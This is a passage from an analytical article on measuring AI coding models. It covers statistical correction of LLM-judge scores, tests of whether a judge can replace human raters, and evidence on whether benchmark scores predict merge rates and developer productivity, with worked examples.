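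estimate = grader's rate on the large set − (grader's rate − experts' rate, both on the labelled set)

Suppose a judge passes 62% of 1,000 patches. On 100 other patches from the same source, it passes 60% and experts accept 45%. The judge's pass rate is 15 points too high on those 100 patches, so the estimated expert acceptance rate for the 1,000 is 62 − 15 = 47%.

The uncertainty depends on the individual disagreements. In the labelled set, the judge passes 17 patches that the experts reject and fails 2 that they accept. Score these as +1 and −1, and the 81 agreements as 0. The average is 0.15 and the variance is 0.19 − 0.15² = 0.1675. The standard error of the estimate combines this with the sampling error in the judge's 62%:

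√(0.1675/100 + 0.62 × 0.38/1,000) ≈ 4.4 points

Without the judge, the 100 expert labels would give an estimate of 45% with a standard error of √(0.45 × 0.55/100) ≈ 5.0 points. Reducing that to 4.4 points would take about 130 labels. The judge's scores on 1,000 patches therefore save only about 30 expert labels, or five hours of a maintainer's time at ten minutes per label.

The judge can contribute more if its verdicts get less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version with an adjustable weight *λ*, which for this example becomes

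estimate = 45% + *λ* × (62% − 60%)

Setting *λ* = 1 gives the original method, and setting *λ* = 0 ignores the judge. The best weight here is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 46% with a standard error of 3.9 points. Using the judge now reduces the standard error as much as about 64 extra labels would, although the gain may be a little smaller because the weight is estimated from the same 100 labels.

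The labelled set also gives a sensitivity of 43/45 and a specificity of 38/55, so the error-rate correction can be tried on the same data.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Equivalent number of expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 expert labels alone | 45% | 5.0 points | 100 |
| Error-rate correction | 48% | 6.0 points | 69 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 47% | 4.4 points | 130 |
| The same with the best weight | 46% | 3.9 points | 164 |

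The error-rate correction does worse than ignoring the judge altogether. It uses the labels only to estimate the two error rates, ignores the experts' own 45%, and then divides by about 0.65, which magnifies the errors in those rates. Lee and colleagues give its variance as

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *b*(1 − *b*)/*m*₀ + *t*² × *a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₁] / (*a* + *b* − 1)²

where *p* is the observed rate on *n* items, *t* is the corrected rate, *a* is sensitivity, *b* is specificity, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of good and bad items with labels.

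They also calculated when this correction beats using the labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85%, and even at 90% the correction helps only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' answers, was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

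In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches mathematically and worked out when prediction-powered methods have the smaller variance. In Fiedler's simulations, the 95% confidence intervals from prediction-powered methods contained the true difference about 95% of the time, even when the judge was poor.

Error-rate correction does have one advantage: it can still work when the quality of the patches changes. Suppose 70% of a new model's patches are good and the judge's error rates stay the same as in the example. The judge passes about 76% of the patches. Correcting with the old error rates gives the right answer, 70%, but subtracting the old 15 points gives 61%. That subtracts too much because a better model produces fewer bad patches for the judge to pass by mistake. Prediction-powered inference therefore requires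 labels from the model under evaluation, while error-rate correction can use older labels if there is good evidence that the error rates haven't changed.

### When a judge saves a lot of labelling

The gain depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the experts' from patch to patch. The judge's overall bias matters less, because the labelled set corrects for it. With the best weight and an unlimited supply of judged items, each expert label is worth 1 / (1 − *r*²) expert labels used without the judge, where *r* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'.

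The table assumes that judge and experts each pass half the patches. In that case *r* equals Cohen's kappa.

| Agreement with the experts | *r* | What 100 expert labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6 | 156 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 278 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 526 |

Most of the benefit comes when *r* is near the top of its range, which few judges of code quality have reached. In the worked example *r* is about 0.66, so even scoring a million patches with the judge would make the 100 expert labels only as informative as about 176 expert labels alone.

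Disagreement between experts also limits the gain. If two experts' verdicts correlate at 0.6, a perfect grader would correlate with one expert at √0.6 under the simple model of random error described earlier, so 100 labels combined with the grader's scores would be at most as informative as 100 / (1 − 0.6) = 250 labels alone.

These formulas also give the number of labels needed for a particular precision. For the judge in the example, a 95% confidence interval of 5 points either way would require about:

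- 380 labels without the judge
- 220 labels with prediction-powered inference, the best weight and unlimited judged items
- 500 labels with error-rate correction and unlimited judged items

Lee and colleagues give a lower figure of about 200 labels for an interval with a total width under 10 points. But their example has an observed rate of 30%, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, which imply a true rate of zero. Their method cuts the interval off at zero, so it is narrower than it would be for a model with a middling score.

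Part of the imprecision comes from having too few of the most useful labels. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of about ten good and ten bad items, then more labels for whichever error rate contributes more uncertainty. With the error rates used earlier and an observed rate of 60%, their rule gives about 1.6 bad items for every good one. A team can't choose this ratio when its patches are unlabelled, but it can if it already has a collection of accepted and rejected work.

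Comparing two models requires more labels than scoring one. If each model has 100 labels and a standard error of 3.9 points, the difference between them has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so a gap must be around 11 points to be statistically significant. Giving both models the same tasks usually reduces this error, because some of the luck in the choice of tasks cancels out. The analysis has to keep the two models' results on each task paired, which Fiedler does by resampling whole questions together with both models' answers. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with an R package for planning such studies.

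### Can a judge replace a human rater?

Some teams want to know whether a model judge could take the place of one of their reviewers. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for this. It needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items that they have rated, and works like this:

1. Leave out one rater.
2. On each item, compare how well the judge and the omitted rater agree with the remaining raters.
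3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the omitted rater, and the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both shares.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus a margin. The margin allows for the cost of human work: 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
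5. Repeat this for every rater and adjust for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

Suppose three maintainers label 100 patches, and the judge and the first maintainer are each compared with the other two. The judge agrees with them better on 10 patches, the first maintainer agrees better on 15, and they tie on 75. Ties count for both, so the judge's share is 85% and the maintainer's is 90%. With the expert margin of 0.2, the judge's share must exceed 90 − 20 = 70%, and the test supports that it does (*t* = −3.0, p ≈ 0.002). With a margin of 0.1, it must exceed 80%, and 100 patches are too few to establish that it does (p ≈ 0.16).

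A judge can therefore win while being somewhat worse than the person it replaces. That may be reasonable, since the judge costs much less, but whoever chooses the margin is deciding how much quality to give up. Even if the judge passes, its average score may be inaccurate and need correcting.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models, the best of them from the time of GPT-4o, on ten datasets. On nine, at least one model passed the test with some kind of prompt. Results often varied within a dataset. When the models rated summaries, for example, most passed on coherence and relevance but failed on consistency and fluency. None of the datasets was a code-review task, but a judge of patches would similarly need separate tests for clarity, design and fit with the repository.

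The test also requires the same people to rate all the items, which is hard to arrange with busy maintainers from different projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and, for each item, at least three of the available human labels. It then replaces one of those labels with the judge's and measures how much agreement changes across the sample.

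By default, disagreement may grow by up to 10%. If human raters have a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04. The judge passes if the agreement of the mixed panels is, with statistical confidence, no more than 0.04 below that of the human panels. (The margin is smaller for larger panels, because one replaced label then makes less difference.)

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Eleven of the datasets didn't meet the requirements of the earlier tests. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%) when prompted to reason step by step, and in 95 (47%) with the best prompt for each combination. Whether a judge passed depended mainly on the dataset, and about 100 items were often enough.

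An automated judge that is good enough to serve as one member of a panel may not be safe to use alone. If the judge always overlooks duplicated code, two humans on a three-member panel can outvote it, but if it replaces the whole panel, nobody will notice the duplication.

Both tests require some agreement among the human raters. When the remaining raters disagree with one another, it is largely chance whether the judge or the omitted rater is closer to them. Omar and colleagues recommend their test only if alpha is at least 0.2. The ratings of issue clarity for SWE-bench Verified, with an alpha of 0.24, would barely meet that threshold.

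### When the labels themselves are uncertain

Correction methods move a score towards the expert labels, including any mistakes in them. Suppose 20% of a model's patches are good and a perfect grader passes exactly those. An expert who misjudges a random 10% of patches accepts 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% of them. Measured against the expert's labels, the grader's sensitivity is 0.18/0.26 ≈ 69% and its specificity is 0.72/0.74 ≈ 97%. Correcting the score with these values raises it from 20%, which was right, to 26%. Prediction-powered inference would do the same. A majority vote of several experts would reduce this error.

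More labels won't help if experts can reasonably reach either verdict on an item. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many rating tasks include such items, and that forcing raters to choose one answer can make a worse judge look like the better one.

Imagine 100 patches. Maintainers agree that 40 are acceptable and 30 are not, and they consider either verdict reasonable for the remaining 30, perhaps because of some stray edits. If they have to choose, they accept 24 of those 30. Now compare two judges:

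| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 70 clear patches | 70 | 55 |
| Verdict on the 30 borderline patches | Rejects all | Accepts all |
| Matches the forced choice on borderline patches | 6 | 24 |
| Agreement with the forced choices | 76% | 79% |
| Verdicts that no maintainer would defend | 0 | 15 |

Judge 2 makes all of the indefensible mistakes but still has the higher agreement, because it decides borderline cases the way these maintainers happened to decide them.

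Guerdan and colleagues tested this with five commercial models that rated whether online comments were toxic. The judge selected by the usual methods performed as much as 34% worse than one selected by methods that allow for several defensible ratings. Toxicity is probably more subjective than whether a patch works, so the effect may be smaller for functional correctness. It could be substantial for mergeability, given how often the engineers at Google disagreed about unnecessary changes.

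Their remedy is to ask raters for every answer they consider reasonable. A reviewer could mark a patch "accept", "reject" or "either", and a judge's verdict would count as an error only if it fell outside that set. The same labels show how much of a score depends on borderline cases. In the example, maintainers would accept from 40% to 70% of the patches, depending on how they treat stray edits. Another thousand labels would make both ends of that range more precise, but the project would still have to decide whether stray edits are acceptable.

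## Whether scores predict rankings, merges and productivity

A benchmark can grade many individual patches incorrectly and still produce scores that help predict, for example, developers' preferences among models or how much work a team will finish. These predictions are hard to check because they concern work outside the benchmark, where people choose the tasks, review the results and decide what to release.

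### How much error a ranking can absorb

A grader that is more lenient towards some models than others can rank them wrongly, but how much extra leniency that takes depends on the gap between their scores. If maintainers accept only patches that pass the tests, then

share of work accepted = pass rate × share of passing patches accepted

In METR's study, maintainers reviewed 63 passing patches from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 30 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet 4.5 would rank below 3.5 Sonnet only if maintainers accepted its passing patches less than about 48% as often (30/63). GPT-5 had 61 passing patches and Claude Opus 4 had 60, so GPT-5 would fall behind if maintainers accepted its passing patches just 2% less often than Claude Opus 4's.

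Ranked by time horizon, GPT-5 fell from second of the five models under the hidden tests to joint last with Claude 3.5 Sonnet when maintainers judged the patches, because its code quality was weaker than that of the Anthropic models. Some of that fall may be due to chance, which could account for differences in acceptance of less than about 17 percentage points with about 60 patches per model.

Across all five models, the two sets of time horizons have a Spearman correlation of about 0.46. With so few models, only a perfect match would be statistically significant at the 5% level. With 20 models, 0.46 would just reach significance. METR's data suggest that a grader's errors can differ by model, but they cover too few models to show how well benchmark rankings match maintainers' rankings in general. Buyers mostly compare models near the top of a leaderboard, where scores are close together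 and small differences in the grader's errors can change the order.

### Agents' pull requests in real projects

Agents now open thousands of pull requests in public projects, and each merge or refusal is a human judgement that researchers can use without paying for it. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (Peng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares 324 pull requests by agents with 83 by people, all intended to make software faster. Projects merged 57% of the agents' pull requests and 65% of the people's.

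With only 83 human pull requests, the 95% confidence interval for that 8-point gap runs from about −4 to 20 points. The comparison was also uneven, because the agents' work came from repositories with at least 100 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity) and the human pull requests came from repositories with at least 500.

The same group fixed both problems in a larger study, *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026). They applied the same 100-star threshold to agent and human pull requests and drew equal numbers of each from every week up to June 2026, 1,130 of each in total.

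| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 54.4% | 73.3% |
| Median time to merge | 5.0 hours | 19.2 hours |
| Median lines added and deleted | 130.5 | 81 |
| Benchmark results as the main evidence, where any was given | 46.1% | 57.2% |

The 19-point gap between the merge rates for agents' pull requests (54.4%) and people's (73.3%) is far too large to be due to chance in sampling. The human rate is a useful reference, like the 68% for human patches in METR's study, because people's pull requests don't all get merged either. The agents' rate is about 74% of the human rate (54.4 / 73.3).

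The cause of the gap is less clear. Peng and colleagues drew both groups from the same pool of repositories, but they didn't pair pull requests within a repository, and agents may have submitted more of their work to projects that reject many pull requests. Qi and colleagues found that such differences matter a great deal. Projects accepted 31% to 37% of performance fixes where the agent had its weakest record in that repository, and 70% where it had its strongest. The type of inefficiency, the tests and the reported measurements didn't distinguish merged fixes from rejected ones.

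That pattern has two plausible explanations, and the data don't distinguish between them. Maintainers may learn from experience which agents do good work on their code, in which case an agent's record is a sign of quality. Or some projects may welcome agents while others don't, in which case the merge rate is weak evidence of the patches' quality.

### Why a merge is an imperfect expert label

The person who merges an agent's pull request is often the person who asked for the change, so a merge rate may not show how much of the work experts approve. According to Qi and colleagues, users of Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open the pull requests from their own accounts, and they merged their own agent's work in 81%, 95% and 84% of merged cases, respectively. Copilot and Devin open pull requests from a bot account, and somebody else merged them in every case where the record shows who did.

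Codex's 73% acceptance rate and Devin's 30% come from quite different approval processes. Self-approval can't explain every difference, since projects accepted only 42% of Cursor's fixes.

Refusals are just as hard to interpret. Of the 480 refused fixes, 61% came with no stated reason. Devin itself closed 37 of its pull requests with a standard message after a week without activity, and in 26 of these no human had written anything. Leaving out those 26 would raise Devin's acceptance rate from 30% to 37%. (Silence can be a polite refusal, so the true figure may be somewhere between.)

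Rejecting a fix may be the right decision even when no reason is given. Qi and colleagues reran 23 rejected fixes that had reported a speed-up and could confirm the full claim for only 6.

Merge rates can mislead when developers give different models different tasks, even if every reviewer is careful. For example, a strong model might succeed on 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, and a weaker model on 90% and 50%. If developers save the strong model for difficult work, 80% of its tasks might be hard, compared with 20% of the weaker model's. The strong model's overall success rate would then be 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67%, lower than the weaker model's 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%.

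Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 10.8 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. But in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) found that developers merged more of the pull requests that named Opus 4.8 than of those that named Fable 5. The data covered 8,686 public pull requests from seven Wednesdays in July and August 2026.

| Comparison | Lead of Opus 4.8 in merge rate, in points | 95% confidence interval |
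|---|---|---|
| All pull requests together | 2.6 | 0.5 to 4.6 |
| Same calendar day | 2.3 | 0.3 to 4.2 |
| Same developer | 2.1 | −0.6 to 4.9 |
| Same developer and repository | 0.9 | −1.7 to 3.5 |

Most of Opus 4.8's lead in merge rate disappears when models are compared on work by the same developer in the same repository. A leaderboard of merge rates would have ranked it first largely because of who used it and in which repositories. This is a reason to distrust the merge-rate ranking, but it isn't evidence for or against SWE-Bench Pro's ranking.

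### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Hua's main study avoids much of this problem by following the same developers as their access to Fable 5 changed. On 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release, a US export control directive led to its suspension for all customers until 1 July. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8. If a higher benchmark score means more finished work, these developers should have finished less during the suspension.

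Hua compared 297 developers who used Fable 5 in its first three days with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The second group served as a control for other changes over those weeks, such as holidays. Hua estimates that access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 4.3.

These developers didn't always use Fable 5 when they had access to it. It appeared in 82% of their pull requests before the suspension but only 27% after it returned. Allowing for this, Hua estimates the effect for a pull request that used Fable 5 at 2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to 8.0.

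Ordinary model upgrades gave a similar result. Hua followed 1,208 developers through five Claude releases in 2026, comparing the week before each switch with the week after. Each new model scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro than the one it replaced, but the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to 0.2). Across these five upgrades and an earlier one that has no SWE-Bench Pro comparison, the number of pull requests merged per week rose by an estimated 2.4% relative to developers who didn't switch (−4.9% to 10.2%).

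The comparisons are careful, but they don't support the paper's title. Merge rates had almost no room to rise, because developers who upgraded were already merging 94.5% of their pull requests. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the suspension study, the developer who opened the pull request had also merged it in 95% of cases. A developer who gets a bad first answer can ask again, fix the code by hand, or never open a pull request. A better model might save an hour of that work without changing the merge rate.

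Hua also looked at outcomes with more room to improve. The share merged within an hour, which started at about 77%, didn't change significantly, and neither did the share that failed an automated check. But none of these outcomes measures the size or difficulty of the finished work, and the interval for weekly merges includes a 10% gain. Only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description, so the results may not apply to the rest.

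Even a true effect of zero would have several possible explanations. Hua thinks developers mostly give agents tasks the older model could already do. If so, the benchmark might correctly show which model is better at harder problems but not predict results on everyday tasks.

Copied fixes may also account for part of the score gap itself. They were common in the Fable 5 runs that Luo and colleagues audited, but we don't know how common they were in the runs behind Anthropic's published scores.

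### METR's trial and the tasks that went missing

Most productivity research compares work with AI to work without it. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

The result surprised METR, partly because the best models of the time could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified issues on their own. METR thinks its later finding about maintainers makes the slowdown slightly less surprising, since a patch that passes its tests may still need a lot of work. The trial didn't test this connection, though it is reasonable. Time spent writing prompts, waiting and checking output could slow a developer down even if the benchmark's grading were perfect.

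The trial is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. METR started a new one in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Developers returning from the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). Newly recruited developers took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), METR calls the data behind these estimates an "unreliable signal" of AI's current effect on productivity. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI, and METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger than its estimates.

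Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40. The average saving across all 100 tasks is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 50% = 23%. If the developer leaves the 40 tasks with 50% savings out of the trial, the measured saving is 5%.

Randomisation can't correct for tasks left out of a trial. Other methods also have weaknesses. In its May 2026 survey of AI use, METR notes that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately, and that data from broad deployment usually suffer from selection effects.

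Even a perfect version of this trial would provide little evidence about whether benchmark scores are valid, because it would measure the value of having AI, while a benchmark is meant to compare models. To test the scores, researchers would have to randomly assign developers to several models with different scores and see whether the higher-scoring ones saved more time. The change in results between METR's two trials isn't a substitute, because the tools and the mix of tasks changed along with the models.

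### One company that doubled its pull requests

A company's own records can cover work that developers would keep out of a trial. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. The company paid for AI tools without usage limits.

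Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase came from changes that affected the whole company. He et al. compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, and attribute a factor of 1.46 to AI use.

The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them. Two other estimators compare adopters only with colleagues who hadn't yet adopted the tools. They give average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He et al. argue that these estimators understate a benefit that grows with experience.

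Making the number a company target doesn't seem to have led people to raise it without doing more work, for instance by splitting one change into several. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and feature and bug-fix work grew faster than routine maintenance.

Merge and revert rates might seem to show that quality held up. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although a footnote says it went from 91% to 85%, so the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, didn't become more common. But the review process changed completely over the same period:

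- The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled.
- The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%.
- The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.
- The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

A merge in 2026 was therefore a weaker sign of expert approval than a merge in 2024. He and colleagues acknowledge that the merge rate is weak evidence of quality once review becomes lenient or automated. The stable revert rate is better evidence and suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse, but it misses problems that developers fix gradually or never notice.

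The study couldn't show whether higher-scoring models bring larger gains. Three Claude releases fell within its period, and the researchers tried to estimate the effect of each. But when they tested a made-up release in August 2025, a month with no new model, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. AI use was rising steeply throughout, so any date in those months would have looked like a turning point.

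The gains also depended on the codebase, so a single benchmark score can't predict them for both new and old repositories. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause of the difference.

### From code to releases

Counting pull requests doesn't show how much software reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of tools and measured their commits, the saved sets of changes that make up a project's history. Autocomplete raised commits by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

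Releases rose by only about 30%, according to MIT Sloan's September 2026 article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* On four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total usage.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and prepare the release, and extra code can't easily replace that work. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is 0 if the two must be used in fixed proportions and rises as they become more interchangeable. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25 for AI and human effort.

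The standard production formula with this elasticity shows how restrictive that is. If we assume, purely for illustration, that coding and other human work count equally, then

output = (½ × coding⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

Coding and human work both start at 1. If coding increases by 180%, to 2.8, and human work stays the same, output rises by about 24%, to about 1.24. Even unlimited coding would raise output only to about 1.26.

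In this example, a model that doubled coding output again would add less than 2% to finished software. A benchmark could measure coding ability perfectly and still forecast releases poorly, so the small rise in releases is weak evidence against a benchmark's grading. Because a commit doesn't have to be good, the large rise in commits is also only weak evidence that the grading is right.
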